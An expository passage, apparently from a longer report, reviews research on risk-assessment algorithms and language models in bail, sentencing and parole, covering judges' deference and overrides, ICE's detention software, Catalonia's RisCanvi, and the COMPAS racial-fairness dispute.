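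One test of an AI model has a human comparison. In 2006, researchers had legal professionals roll loaded dice before sentencing a shoplifter. Those who rolled a 9 gave 7.81 months on average, about two and a half months more than the 5.28 given by those who rolled a 3. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of Jev, a commercial model that returns ratings and probabilities instead of text. Jev was told the result of a dice roll and then asked to sentence a shoplifter. Its sentence differed by only 0.30 months between the same two rolls.

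That is a large improvement, although Jev had to answer on a scale from three to nine months, which limited how far its answers could move. The dice study is also famous, and a model may do better on a test that resembles something in its training data. Jev answered a well-known probability puzzle correctly all 500 times, then got a reworded version wrong all 500 times. A court testing a sentencing model would therefore do better to write new cases than to reuse published ones.

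*When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) suggests that names and other cues may also sway models more in real cases than in invented ones. The study changed these cues in 300 descriptions drawn from COMPAS records and gave them to GPT-5.2, which changed its decision more often than a group of 11 models had on made-up criminal cases. The choice of model could explain part of that gap, since the study tested only one on the real data.

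The choice of model can affect a sentence as much as any detail in the file. Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, asked several models to sentence a receptionist who had stolen from patients. DeepSeek V3.1 gave her about two years on average and Gemini 2.5 Flash almost four. DeepSeek also added about a year if the thief was a doctor, while the other models gave both nearly the same sentence. Claude Sonnet 4 produced no usable sentence. This is a small study by a high-school student, with about ten answers for each version of the case, so the exact figures aren't very reliable. But a gap of nearly two years is about as large as the differences between judges that such tools are supposed to remove. Using one model would make a single court more consistent, but sentences could still differ between counties that bought different models.

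### What courts have done with language models

In March 2023, Justice Anoop Chitkara of the Punjab and Haryana High Court in India was deciding whether to grant bail to a man accused of taking part in a fatal assault. He asked ChatGPT what the law on bail is "when the assailants assaulted with cruelty," quoted the answer in his order, and refused bail. He wrote in the order that he had consulted ChatGPT only for a broader picture of bail law and that the answer was not an opinion on the merits of the case.

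ChatGPT did not recommend detention for this defendant. It was given none of the evidence against him, and the judge's question already included the most important finding, that the attack was cruel. When a judge asks a leading question, the answer will tend to be a fluent restatement of her own view. India's proposed ban on AI in bail decisions might still allow general legal questions like this one.

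In a survey of US federal judges, legal research was also the most common use of AI, and 22.4% said they used AI at least weekly, according to Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026).

The Los Angeles County Superior Court began testing an AI assistant for judges in February 2026, and the court in Riverside County is testing it too. The company Learned Hand builds it with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The tool can draft orders and research memos, according to CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026). It also summarizes long motions and drafts tentative rulings, which a judge may share with the parties before a hearing. The Los Angeles trial started with six civil judges. Briefly's *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings* quotes the court's spokesman as saying that the tool "does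 not supplant the judicial officer's independent role."

The courts have described the tool as a drafting assistant, mostly for civil and probate cases, and have not reported using it to score defendants or to propose bail or a prison term. But according to HSJ Chronicle's *California judges are testing a new AI clerk*, contracts and emails show that they also discussed or authorized possible tests in criminal and family divisions. CalMatters warns that people won't know whether the tool is being used on their case. If a criminal court did adopt it, drafting would be hard to separate from recommending, because a draft order denying release amounts to a recommendation to detain.

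The best evidence on how a language model affects working judges comes from Pakistan. For *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) built an assistant called JudgeGPT on Pakistani statutes and rulings and randomly divided 1,559 trial judges into three groups. One group got the assistant and training in how to use it, another got the assistant but only a general course on technology and law, and the third got only the general course.

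Judges with the specific training used the assistant about four times as much as those without it, mostly to clarify legal concepts and improve their drafts. A district with a typical share of these judges resolved an estimated 6.3% more cases a year, and appeals fell slightly.

That is a good result for an overloaded court system. The trial mainly measured the number of cases resolved, appeals and the quality of the writing, none of which shows whether anyone got a fairer sentence. Fewer appeals could mean that decisions were better, or that losing parties found a well-written judgment harder to argue with.

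### Do written reasons make a proposal easier to check?

A risk tool gives a judge a number, while a language model can give her two pages of argument. Learned Hand's founder, Shlomo Klapper, says the written argument makes the tool's work easier to verify, because judges can see which sources a statement comes from. Nathan Hochman, the Los Angeles district attorney, worries that a draft ruling could sway a judge before she does her own analysis, according to KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026). That would be a form of automation bias, and it could be stronger when the draft is well written.

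*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found some support for both men. Its participants, who were not judges, answered logic questions from the law school admission test with help from an AI that was right 60% of the time. Those who saw just the AI's answer corrected 27.5% of its mistakes, while those who also saw its written reasons corrected 47.5% and followed its correct answers more often. The group that saw the reasons did better than the AI alone, but still missed more than half of its errors.

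On visual puzzles, by contrast, seeing the AI's explanation after its answer made participants more confident but no more accurate. In a second puzzle experiment, people who got written explanations corrected 16% of the AI's errors, compared with 37.5% for people who saw the probability the AI assigned to each answer. With 20 people in each group, that gap could be due to chance.

This is probably because a reader can follow a verbal argument line by line and find the bad step, while a description of a visual pattern is hard to test. A proposed sentence contains some claims that are easy to check and some that are hard to check. If a model writes that Hale has two felony convictions, the judge can open his record and see that he has one misdemeanor. If it cites a case, she can read it. But if it writes that his conduct "warrants eighteen months," she has nothing to look up, and the paragraph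 would read just as well with twelve months or twenty-four.

Checking citations and facts also takes time, which judges at busy courts don't have. Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, argue that language models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers, even for working out what a contract or statute means. A judge can at least check such an answer against the text.

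A written reason may also have little to do with why the model chose the outcome. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran told GPT-4o to decide the war crimes appeal as a legal realist, someone who gives weight to morality and social consequences as well as legal rules. It upheld the conviction again and wrote a new justification about the realities of modern warfare. When they asked it to assess the trial court's decision as a scholar, its answers began to depend on how sympathetic the defendant was, but it never mentioned sympathy in its explanations.

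The federal judges' written reasons didn't mention sympathy either. Three of the 31 judges wrote reasons that supported the opposite of the decision they had marked, a mistake GPT-4o never made.

A court can run the same case through a model repeatedly, which it can't do with a judge. Before anyone saw a proposal for Hale, staff could submit his file 20 times, changing his name, the order of the documents and other details that shouldn't matter. If the answers all fell between 17 and 19 months, the judge would know that the proposal was at least stable. If they ranged from 10 to 30 months, she could treat the draft's 18 months as close to arbitrary, even if the reasons given for it sounded good.

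## Do judges defer too much or too little?

Critics of risk tools worry that busy judges will follow whatever a tool recommends, while supporters complain that judges keep rejecting good advice. Counting how often judges agree with a tool can't settle the argument, because following advice is often sensible. A judge shows automation bias only when she follows a recommendation that other information in front of her shows to be wrong. The same judge can also make the opposite mistake of rejecting a recommendation that is right.

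Suppose a tool advises two judges on 100 defendants each, giving each judge 80 good recommendations and 20 bad ones.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Good recommendations followed | 80 of 80 | 70 of 80 |
| Bad recommendations followed | 10 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Agreement with the tool | 90% | 90% |
| Right decisions | 90 | 70 |

Judge A catches half of the tool's mistakes and makes better decisions than the tool would alone. Judge B catches none, rejects ten good recommendations, and makes worse decisions than the tool. Both judges agree with the tool equally often, so a court that published only agreement rates would report the same figure for each.

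In real cases, nobody can sort the recommendations into good and bad so neatly. If a judge follows a recommendation to release a defendant who then misses court, that doesn't prove the recommendation was wrong, since about one in ten defendants with a 10% risk of missing court will miss it. So researchers have to judge overrides across many cases.

### When judges overrule the tool

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 cases before 62 bail judges between October 2016 and March 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic city that gives its judges a locally developed risk tool. The judges overrode 12% of the tool's recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain. The tool still influenced the judges, as the release rate dropped by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the advice changed from release to detention.

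An override may mean only that the judge is stricter or more lenient than whoever chose the cut-off. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the tool at the judge's own release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 14 of them miss court or get arrested. If only 12 of the 80 defendants with the lowest scores would have done so, her overrides made the choice of defendants worse.

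She jailed some of those 80 people, so we can't observe whether they would have got into trouble if released. This is called the selective labels problem. But the court assigned cases more or less at random, and some judges released nearly everyone with a low score. For each cut-off, the researchers plotted the judges' release rates for people below it against how often the people they released got into trouble. They then extended the line to a release rate of 100% to estimate how often people would get into trouble if a judge released everyone below that cut-off.

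About 90% of the judges did worse than the tool, and the other 10% did better. On average, the judges' choices raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than if they had chosen defendants at random, though the uncertainty range for that estimate is wide, from about 42% to 97%.

Of the people the judges released, 15.9% missed court or were arrested. The researchers estimate that the rate would have been 14.7% if the judges had released everyone, which would mean the people they jailed were lower risk on average than the people they released. That gap is small enough to be due to chance. The comparison with the tool is more reliable, and its result was similar when the researchers counted only violent arrests, so the judges don't seem to have been accepting more missed hearings in exchange for less violence.

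The Dane County trial seems to show the opposite, but its result depended partly on how strict the county's table was. Angelova and colleagues hold the release rate fixed, so their comparison measures only who is better at choosing which people to release.

Judges in the mid-Atlantic city also had little chance to learn much from hearings. They generally decided beforehand, from a written report. The defendant then appeared by video from jail for less than five minutes, and a prosecutor was almost never present. A judge who hears from lawyers on both sides might override more wisely.

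### What the better judges noticed

The better judges in Angelova and colleagues' study overrode the tool no less often than the others and had no more experience. Police work was the only background fact that clearly predicted performance, with former officers about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges. Both groups used the facts in the formula in much the same way, but they seem to have differed in how they used the other information in the report.

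The weaker judges were more reluctant than the better ones to release people who had an out-of-state address or no telephone number, although neither strongly predicted trouble. They were also more willing to release people whose reports noted an aggravating factor, such as a threat to someone in the community, even though such factors did predict trouble. The weaker judges set money bail more often, while the better ones more often ordered supervision or conditions related to drugs and alcohol.

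In the same study, the weaker judges' release rates fell by 5.6 percentage points over the four shifts after another judge's defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. The better judges' rates hardly changed. Such an arrest gives a judge almost no information about her next defendant. Across all the judges, the extra detentions fell mainly on people whom the tool recommended releasing.

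Twenty-eight of the judges answered a survey about how they decide whether to set money bail. The better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford, and less to race. The survey is small, and judges may not know or admit what influences them, but their answers fit the court records.

Most of these judges deferred too little, but a few were right to override the tool as often as they did. A rule that discouraged every override would also restrain the judges whose overrides help. A court could instead look at each judge's track record, because results in the first half of the period predicted results in the second half fairly well. But the researchers warn that their estimates for single judges are generally too imprecise to measure individual performance reliably.

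There is similar evidence on federal officers who supervise people after conviction. These officers can change the risk level that the PCRA assigns, but Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues concluded in *Risk Assessment Overrides* that the changes moved people between levels without improving the predictions.

### Following advice for cover

A judge can follow a recommendation that contains no new information. Before June 2011, pretrial officers in Kentucky could tell a judge over the phone whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high, but gave no recommendation. The state's 2011 law then recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. Because the scoring formula stayed the same, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) could separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the score.

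The "moderate" risk category ended at 13 points on a 24-point scale. After the law took effect, a defendant with 13 points got the lenient recommendation and one with 14 did not, although their risk was nearly the same. Judges had already treated the two differently because one was labeled "moderate" and the other "high," so Albright measured how much the gap in treatment grew.

For these marginal cases, the recommendation raised the share of lenient decisions by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points. This was an increase of roughly 30 to 40%, since 16% of defendants with 14 points were getting such decisions. Albright gives a range because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which Albright estimates they had already been doing in about 80% of cases.

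Across all low- and moderate-risk defendants, lenient decisions rose from 31% to about 46%. Judges had moved much closer to the advice but still rejected it more than half the time. They could do so by giving the officer on the phone a brief reason, such as "flight risk."

Among people arrested for misdemeanors who had none of the tool's risk factors, lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%. A judge could tell without any tool that these people were low-risk, so the rise is the clearest sign that judges weren't just learning about risk.

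Albright's explanation is that the recommendation lowers the cost of a mistake to the judge, who risks more blame for a bad release than for a needless detention. In Albright's model, the judge compares two products:

- the chance that a released defendant gets into trouble, multiplied by the blame she would then take;
- the chance that money bail keeps him in jail, multiplied by what it costs her to have jailed him.

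Suppose a judge thinks a defendant has a 30% chance of getting into trouble if she releases him, and the blame she would then face is 10 on some scale. Her expected blame is 3. Setting bail has a 50% chance of keeping him in jail, which would be a harm to her of 5 on the same scale, so her expected harm is 2.5. She sets bail because 2.5 is less than 3. If the legislature recommends release, she can say that she only followed the law. If that cuts the blame from 10 to 8, her expected blame falls to 2.4 and she releases him, even though she still thinks his risk is 30%.

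The results fit this theory, but Albright didn't measure blame. Judges might also have followed the recommendation because they thought the legislature was entitled to set the policy, or used it as a default when they were undecided. Still, several judges in Virginia said that a low score protected them from public anger, and officials can also be blamed for decisions that don't match a risk assessment. Albright mentions a Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime. Critics pointed out that the bail was inconsistent with the man's risk assessment.

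If Albright is right, much of what looks like deference to a machine is judges protecting themselves from blame. This isn't ordinary automation bias, because the judge hasn't mistaken bad advice for good. But a recommendation to detain would protect her in the same way and push her toward the choice that was already safer for her.

### Immigration officers and the missing option

The strongest deference to a tool appears outside the criminal courts, at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). ICE officers use software to help them decide whether to detain or release people while their immigration cases continue. The software could originally recommend detention, release, or referral to a supervisor. On June 5, 2017, ICE removed the release option and made referrals much rarer. The software then recommended detention in more than nine in ten cases.

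*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) compared decisions just before and just after the change. Releases fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%. Officers followed the detention advice almost as often as before, even though a recommendation that nearly everybody gets provides very little information about the person being considered. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release.

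These officers had never deferred to the tool across the board. While it could still recommend release, they rejected that advice well over half the time. Hausman sets their record beside those of the judges in Angelova's city and in Virginia:

| Who decided | Overrode lenient advice | Overrode strict advice |
|---|---|---|
| Bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city | 12% | 54% |
| Sentencing judges in Virginia | 57% | 27% |
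| ICE officers before June 2017 | Well over half | Almost never |

(In Virginia, the "strict advice" was an empty box where a recommendation for leniency would have gone.)

The ICE officers followed the tool when it recommended what they tended to do anyway. Utah's judges did much the same when they rejected most of the PSA's recommendations to release. A single agreement rate would average the two columns and hide this pattern. *The Human Factor*, another study of the ICE tool, suggests that enforcement priorities and the agents' own political preferences influence how they use it.

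The officers also work for the agency that changed the software, so they may have read the change as an instruction and obeyed it. Evans and Koulish (2020) obtained the tool's algorithm and concluded in *Manipulating Risk* that political preferences drove its recommendations more than risk did. When ICE changed the software, it also altered the flight-risk scores, so Hausman can't say how much of the fall in releases came from the missing recommendation.

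Judges are more independent than ICE officers, and Hausman knows of no court where judges almost never override advice to detain. The ICE case is a better warning about who controls a tool than about how judges would respond to it, because ICE halved its releases by changing which recommendations its tool could make, without having to announce a new detention policy.

### Catalonia's prisons

RisCanvi, which Catalonia's prisons have used since 2009, is another common example of people deferring to an algorithm. Staff assess inmates on up to 43 factors, and the software rates their risk as low, medium or high. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) says the ratings support evaluations by social workers, psychologists and lawyers on the prison staff, which courts consider when an inmate asks for parole.

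About a hundred of the staff act as validators, who can disagree with the software's rating. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* quotes Jordi Camps, an official in the Catalan justice department, who estimated that validators agree with the software "in 95% of cases, if not more."

The software does make mistakes. Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit for the Catalan government, found that the full version had rated as high-risk only 28% of the people who later committed a violent offense. But 95% agreement doesn't show whether the validators were paying attention. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 inmates go on to commit a violent offense and that the tool rates 36 of them too low. The validators would agree with the tool more than 96% of the time whether they corrected those 36 ratings or changed 36 at random.

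In a 2026 article on RisCanvi and a Spanish police tool, Martínez Cristóbal argues that human oversight doesn't work in practice because automation bias and institutional pressure to be cautious lead staff to set aside their own judgment. He relies on laws, technical evaluations and official documents, which can show why staff might defer but not how often they defer to a wrong rating.

Castillo Ocaranza, a computer scientist who has worked on several studies of RisCanvi, says it is about as accurate as human experts and tends to be more lenient. If so, validators may agree with it because they would have reached a similar rating anyway, and some may be releasing people they would otherwise have held. To find out, researchers would need to know what validators thought before they saw the software's rating.

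### Asking people before and after

*A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment* (Portela, Castillo and colleagues, 2024) reports a laboratory experiment in which people predicted whether released prisoners would return to prison for a new crime within two years. Some participants then saw the prediction of a machine learning version of RisCanvi and could revise their own. The participants included online workers, data scientists, criminology students, and professionals who use RisCanvi.

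In this experiment, people moved their answers toward the algorithm's and became slightly more accurate, so following the advice helped on the whole. The students and professionals predicted better than the online workers. In group discussions afterward, professionals said they wouldn't want a fully automated system but valued the tool for training, consistency, and double-checking difficult cases.

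Earlier experiments found both too much and too little deference. Portela and colleagues report that online workers tend to rely too much on an algorithm's predictions, while experienced decision-makers are more inclined to depart from them. Some people abandon an algorithm after seeing it make one mistake, even if it is more accurate than they are on average. Participants in Green and Chen (2019) sometimes couldn't tell how well they or the algorithm were doing, which left them with no good basis for deciding when to override it.

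These results don't directly show how judges behave. The online workers had no experience, and nobody went to jail because of their answers. Pruss adds that experiments on why people reject algorithms have mostly studied the individual and the software and neglected the organization around them. The organization may have mattered most in Kentucky and at ICE.

Experiments with actual judges are rare. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) showed judges PSA recommendations for six defendants, along with the changes in the facts that would have made those recommendations milder. The 2026 trial with Pakistani judges was much larger, but it didn't measure how often judges copied the assistant's errors.

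The evidence suggests that people are most likely to follow a tool when it recommends what they were already inclined to do, when departing from it would expose them to blame or a supervisor's scrutiny, and when they have little knowledge of their own to rely on. Deference also tends to fade over time, as it did in Virginia and Travis County. Automation bias should therefore be strongest when a new judge with a heavy caseload receives a recommendation to detain, though no study has tested this prediction directly.

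### How a court could test for automation bias

A proper test would give judges some recommendations that are known to be wrong, with evidence of the error in the file. *Decision support tools* (Castillo Ocaranza, 2025) describes a broadly similar experiment on face matching, in which people got help ranging from a highly accurate AI to a simulated malfunction. A court could run such a test on its own judges, using invented defendants.

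For example, the researchers could take Hale, the invented defendant with two 5s on the PSA, and add to his assessment a missed hearing that belongs to another man of the same name. In New Jersey, this would change his recommendation to "No Release Recommended." Anyone who compared the assessment with the court record in his file would see the mistake. Half the judges would get the file with the wrong recommendation, and the other half would get it with no recommendation.

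The second group is essential because some judges would jail Hale anyway. If 15% of judges jail him without advice and 40% do so with the wrong advice, the recommendation accounts for the 25-point difference. Most of the files should contain correct recommendations, so that judges don't start looking for errors. Those files would also show how often the same judges reject good advice. Judges should have no more time per file than they normally get. They would still know that somebody was watching, so the true rate of automation bias is probably higher than the test would find.

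The planted mistakes should be plain errors of fact. Singh and Castillo point out that several equally accurate formulas can give the same person different ratings, so in a close case there may be no wrong answer for the judge to catch.

Researchers can also study the scoring errors that courts actually make, without deceiving anyone. Albright cites a 2012 study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl of cases in which someone had miscalculated the recommended sentence under sentencing guidelines. Mistaken recommendations, whether too high or too low, changed the sentences that judges gave. People did these calculations, not software, but the study is about the closest thing to direct evidence of automation bias in real courtrooms.

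A county that uses the PSA could repeat the study by having auditors rescore a random sample of old cases from the original records. The auditors would then compare judges' decisions about wrongly scored defendants with their decisions about similar defendants whose scores were right. If an auditor finds someone who is still in jail because of a miscounted hearing, the auditor has to tell the court that day, regardless of the effect on the study.

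## Do recommendations widen racial and economic disparities?

A judge who overrides a tool more often for some defendants than for others can create a disparity that the recommendations didn't have. But most of the public argument about race has concerned errors in the scores themselves, and it began with COMPAS.

### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016 ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, obtained the COMPAS scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 and checked who was arrested again within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts any score above "low" as a prediction that the person will reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had such a score. The opposite error, a low score for someone who did reoffend, was more common for white reoffenders (48%) than for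 Black reoffenders (28%).

Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, answered that a higher score meant the same thing for both groups. ProPublica's own figures roughly support this. Among defendants scored above "low," 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp argued in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (2016) that ProPublica had failed to show racial bias in COMPAS.

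Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, later found that a data-processing mistake by ProPublica had inflated the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it hardly changed the false positive rates, so ProPublica's main finding still held. But the share of high scorers who reoffended must have been lower than either side thought.

### How both sides could be right

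Suppose a tool scores two groups of 1,000 people each. Half of Group A and a fifth of Group B will reoffend. In each group, the tool flags 70% of the people who will reoffend, and 60% of its flags are correct.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 350 (70%) | 140 (70%) |
| Other people flagged | 233 | 93 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 350 of 583 (60%) | 140 of 233 (60%) |
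| False positive rate | 233 of 500 (47%) | 93 of 800 (12%) |

Northpointe could say that a flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, while ProPublica could say that a person who would not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in Group A as in the other group. Group A has more correct flags because it has more reoffenders. If 60% of flags are correct in both groups, Group A must also have more wrong flags, and these are spread across fewer people who would not reoffend.

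Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the formula behind this. If *p* is the share of a group who reoffend, *v* the share of flags that are correct, and *c* the share of reoffenders flagged, then:

False positive rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*) / *v* × *c*

The false positive rate is 1 × 0.667 × 0.7, or 47%, for Group A and 0.25 × 0.667 × 0.7, or 12%, for Group B. If *v* and *c* are the same for both groups but *p* is not, the false positive rates must differ unless every flag is correct. In the Broward County data, *p* was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

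The general result comes from Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They considered three conditions that people might reasonably expect a fair score to meet:

- the score is calibrated within each group, so it means the same risk in both;
- people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups;
- people who don't reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

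They proved that a score can meet all three only if the two groups reoffend at the same rate or the score predicts perfectly. It can come close only if one of those conditions is nearly true. The proof applies to any method of estimating risk, so a judge who wrote down her own percentages would face the same limit.

A court could equalize the false positive rates by lowering Group A's to 12%. If 60% of the group's flags still had to be correct, the tool could flag only about 88 of the group's 500 reoffenders, instead of 350. Setting a higher cut-off for Group A would also lower its rate, but the court would then treat two people with the same risk differently because of their group. Chouldechova thinks it may sometimes be best to let the share of correct flags differ between groups, for instance by using separate cut-offs.

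If a flag adds a year to a sentence, people in Group A who would not reoffend will serve about four months longer on average than such people in Group B. So ProPublica found a real burden on Black defendants who did not reoffend. But the gap in false positive rates doesn't show that the formula was defective, because any calibrated tool with a single cut-off would probably produce such a gap where reoffending rates differ this much.

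### Arrest records and past policing

Northpointe's defense depends on new arrests being a fair measure of reoffending. Suppose 300 of every 1,000 people in each of two neighborhoods commit a crime, but police arrest half of the offenders in the first neighborhood and a quarter in the second. A tool trained on those arrests would put the average risk at 15% in the first neighborhood and 7.5% in the second. It would be perfectly calibrated for arrests but would rate the first neighborhood as twice as dangerous, even though people in both commit crimes at the same rate.

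The same score would also correspond to different chances of committing a crime in the two neighborhoods. A 15% chance of arrest would mean a 30% chance in the heavily policed neighborhood and a 60% chance in the other.

Mayson, in *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), argues that this problem affects all prediction, because anyone who predicts the future must rely on the past. A judge who counts a defendant's earlier arrests against him relies on the same policing as the formula does, but less consistently. Black and white Americans use marijuana at about the same rate, for example, but police have arrested Black people for it at a much higher rate. In 2017, the national arrest rate for Black people was at least twice the white rate for nearly every type of crime.

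Unequal arrest rates can have two causes, and Mayson thinks each calls for a different response. Police may arrest one group more often for the same behavior. Developers should then predict something that policing distorts less, and if they can't find a fair measure, the state has no basis for using the predictions to detain people. The other possible cause is that the groups commit a particular crime at different rates. Where they do, Mayson attributes the difference to poverty and segregation, and no change to the formula could remove the disparity without making the predictions less accurate. A tool altered to ignore the difference would miss more crimes by members of the higher-rate group, and most of the victims would belong to that group too, because most crime is intraracial.

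It is often hard to tell which cause is responsible, because nobody has a full record of who offends. Police clear fewer than half of reported violent crimes by arrest, and fewer than a fifth of reported property crimes.

New York City's release assessment offers some evidence for changing what a tool predicts. It estimates whether a defendant will return to court rather than whether police will arrest them. From 2021 through 2023, it recommended release on recognizance for 87% of Black, 88% of Hispanic and 85% of white defendants. Data Collaborative for Justice suggests that predicting court appearance may be why the assessment doesn't rate Black defendants as riskier, whereas some tools that predict arrest do.

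Mayson also wants support to be the courts' normal response to risk. The 233 harmless people flagged in Group A suffer a serious wrong if they are jailed, but lose very little if they are given help finding a job. Support would therefore reduce the harm of unequal errors even if the errors themselves stayed the same.

### New York's judges

New York's judges did not treat defendants as equally as the assessment did. In violent felony cases, it recommended release on recognizance for 78% of Black and Hispanic defendants and 77% of white defendants. Data Collaborative for Justice reports what judges did with the people it recommended releasing:

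| Judge's decision | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release on recognizance | 26% | 32% | 43% |
| Bail or detention | 44% | 39% | 29% |

(Most of the others got supervised release.)

The gap of 17 percentage points between Black and white defendants falls to 9 points once the researchers account for differences in charge, criminal history, housing, borough and other factors. Across all charges, the adjusted gap is 3 points.

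The researchers think judges give too much weight to criminal history and unstable housing, which the assessment already counts. People with no current address were about half as likely as people with long-standing addresses to get the recommended release. This is an economic disparity, and it may also be a source of the racial one.

Judges had some reason to distinguish between people whom the assessment recommended releasing, because those with lower scores were slightly less likely to come to court. In an earlier test, 96% of people with the top score attended every court date, compared with 93% of those one or two points below it. But in violent felony cases, judges released 39% of the top scorers and 29% of the people just below them.

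The remaining 9 points could reflect racial bias, or differences between cases that the data don't record. The researchers had only broad charge categories, one of which combined robbery, sex offenses, homicide and kidnapping. New York law also requires judges to consider facts that the assessment leaves out, such as whether the alleged crime caused serious harm.

The study also doesn't show that the assessment made anything worse, because it has no comparison group of judges without the assessment and the researchers couldn't tell whether judges had looked at the recommendations. Racial gaps in the city's bail decisions also predate the current assessment. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) attributed two-thirds of New York's Black-white gap in release rates to judges' treatment of defendants rather than to differences in defendants' risk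 of pretrial misconduct. *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Yang, 2018) found racial bias in Miami and Philadelphia that judges' use of race as a clue to risk could not fully explain.

### Uneven leniency in Kentucky and Virginia

Kentucky provides better evidence that advice can widen a gap, because researchers can compare decisions made before and after the state introduced the advice. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, Albright (2019) examined about 383,000 decisions involving men and found that judges were more likely to override the 2011 law's default of release without money bail if the defendant was Black.

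In the later study of the same law, Albright estimated that the recommendation raised the share of lenient decisions by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants but only 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the law, judges treated Black and white defendants at low or moderate risk about equally. Afterward, white defendants were 10 points more likely than Black defendants to get a lenient decision.

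Most of this came from differences between judges, since those who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation. Suppose one county has 900 white and 100 Black defendants, and another has 300 of each. Judges in both counties initially grant leniency to 30% of defendants of each race. After the law, judges in the first county raise this to 50% for both races, while judges in the second change nothing. Across the two counties, 45% of white defendants but only 35% of Black defendants now get leniency, even though no judge treats the races differently.

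When Albright compared defendants before the same judge, the racial difference in the law's effect shrank by 75%, and the remaining difference could have been due to chance. The 2019 analysis had found weaker evidence that individual judges also treated moderate-risk defendants differently by race. Albright suggests that the recommendation may have given judges less political protection in racially mixed places, or that judges in larger counties had more experience and took less notice of new advice. Neither explanation has much direct evidence.

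This also explains why Megan Stevenson found that the law had no effect on racial disparities, since her method removed differences between courts. Her result suggests that the law didn't widen disparities within individual courts, but Black defendants statewide still benefited less from it.

Black defendants were 9.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to get a lenient decision. If judges had followed every recommendation, the gap would still have been 3.3 points, because Black defendants had higher risk scores on average.

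Virginia's judges also gave Black defendants longer sentences than white defendants with the same score. That gap may be older than the tool, but it shows that giving two defendants the same score doesn't ensure that judges treat them alike.

### Rich and poor defendants

A risk score can also change how a judge responds to a defendant's poverty. Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice decision making* describes a study in which Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020) gave 340 judges a written case about a man convicted of a drug offense and asked for a sentence. Some judges read that he was a casual construction worker who had dropped out of high school, and others read that he was a computer technician with a degree. Half of the judges also saw a risk assessment, which was the same in both versions. The table shows how likely judges were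 to send him to jail or prison.

| Defendant | No risk assessment | Risk assessment shown |
|---|---|---|
| Relatively poor | 45.8% | 61.2% |
| Relatively affluent | 59.5% | 44.4% |

The assessment made judges harsher on the poor man and more lenient with the affluent one. The researchers think that judges who didn't see it treated poverty as a partial excuse for the crime, while judges it had reminded of risk treated poverty as a sign that he would offend again. The two effects almost cancel out, so a court that counted only how many people its judges sent to jail would see little change.

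The experiment probably overstates the effect in real courts. The researchers chose a medium-risk defendant whose crime could justify either probation or jail, and the judges had only a few pages of information. Virginia's judges seem to have behaved differently. They were more lenient with unemployed people than the scores suggested.

In *Pretrial Risk Assessment, Release Recommendations, and Racial Bias* (2023), Zottola, Desmarais and colleagues gave 246 people who work in pretrial courts invented cases that varied the defendant's race and risk. Participants were more likely to recommend conditions on release for high-risk defendants than for low-risk ones, but only when the defendants were white. For Black defendants, the risk level made no clear difference, so a low score helped them less. Stating the risk as a percentage or a frequency, or as a chance of success instead of failure, didn't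 change the recommendations, so better wording on the judge's printout may not fix this disparity.

At bail hearings, recommendations can also help poor defendants by sparing them money bail. Sloan and colleagues say risk scores can reduce detention among low-risk defendants, most of whom are poor, though the gains they found in Travis County soon faded. In Dane County, the printouts made small amounts of cash bail more likely for defendants with high arrest scores, which hurt those who were poor.

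### Studies that found no added disparity

The Dane County trial found no significant change in racial fairness. It is better evidence about a tool's effect than anything from New York because it randomly assigned who saw the PSA. In Pittsburgh, racial disparities in detention were smaller among judges who followed release recommendations more often.

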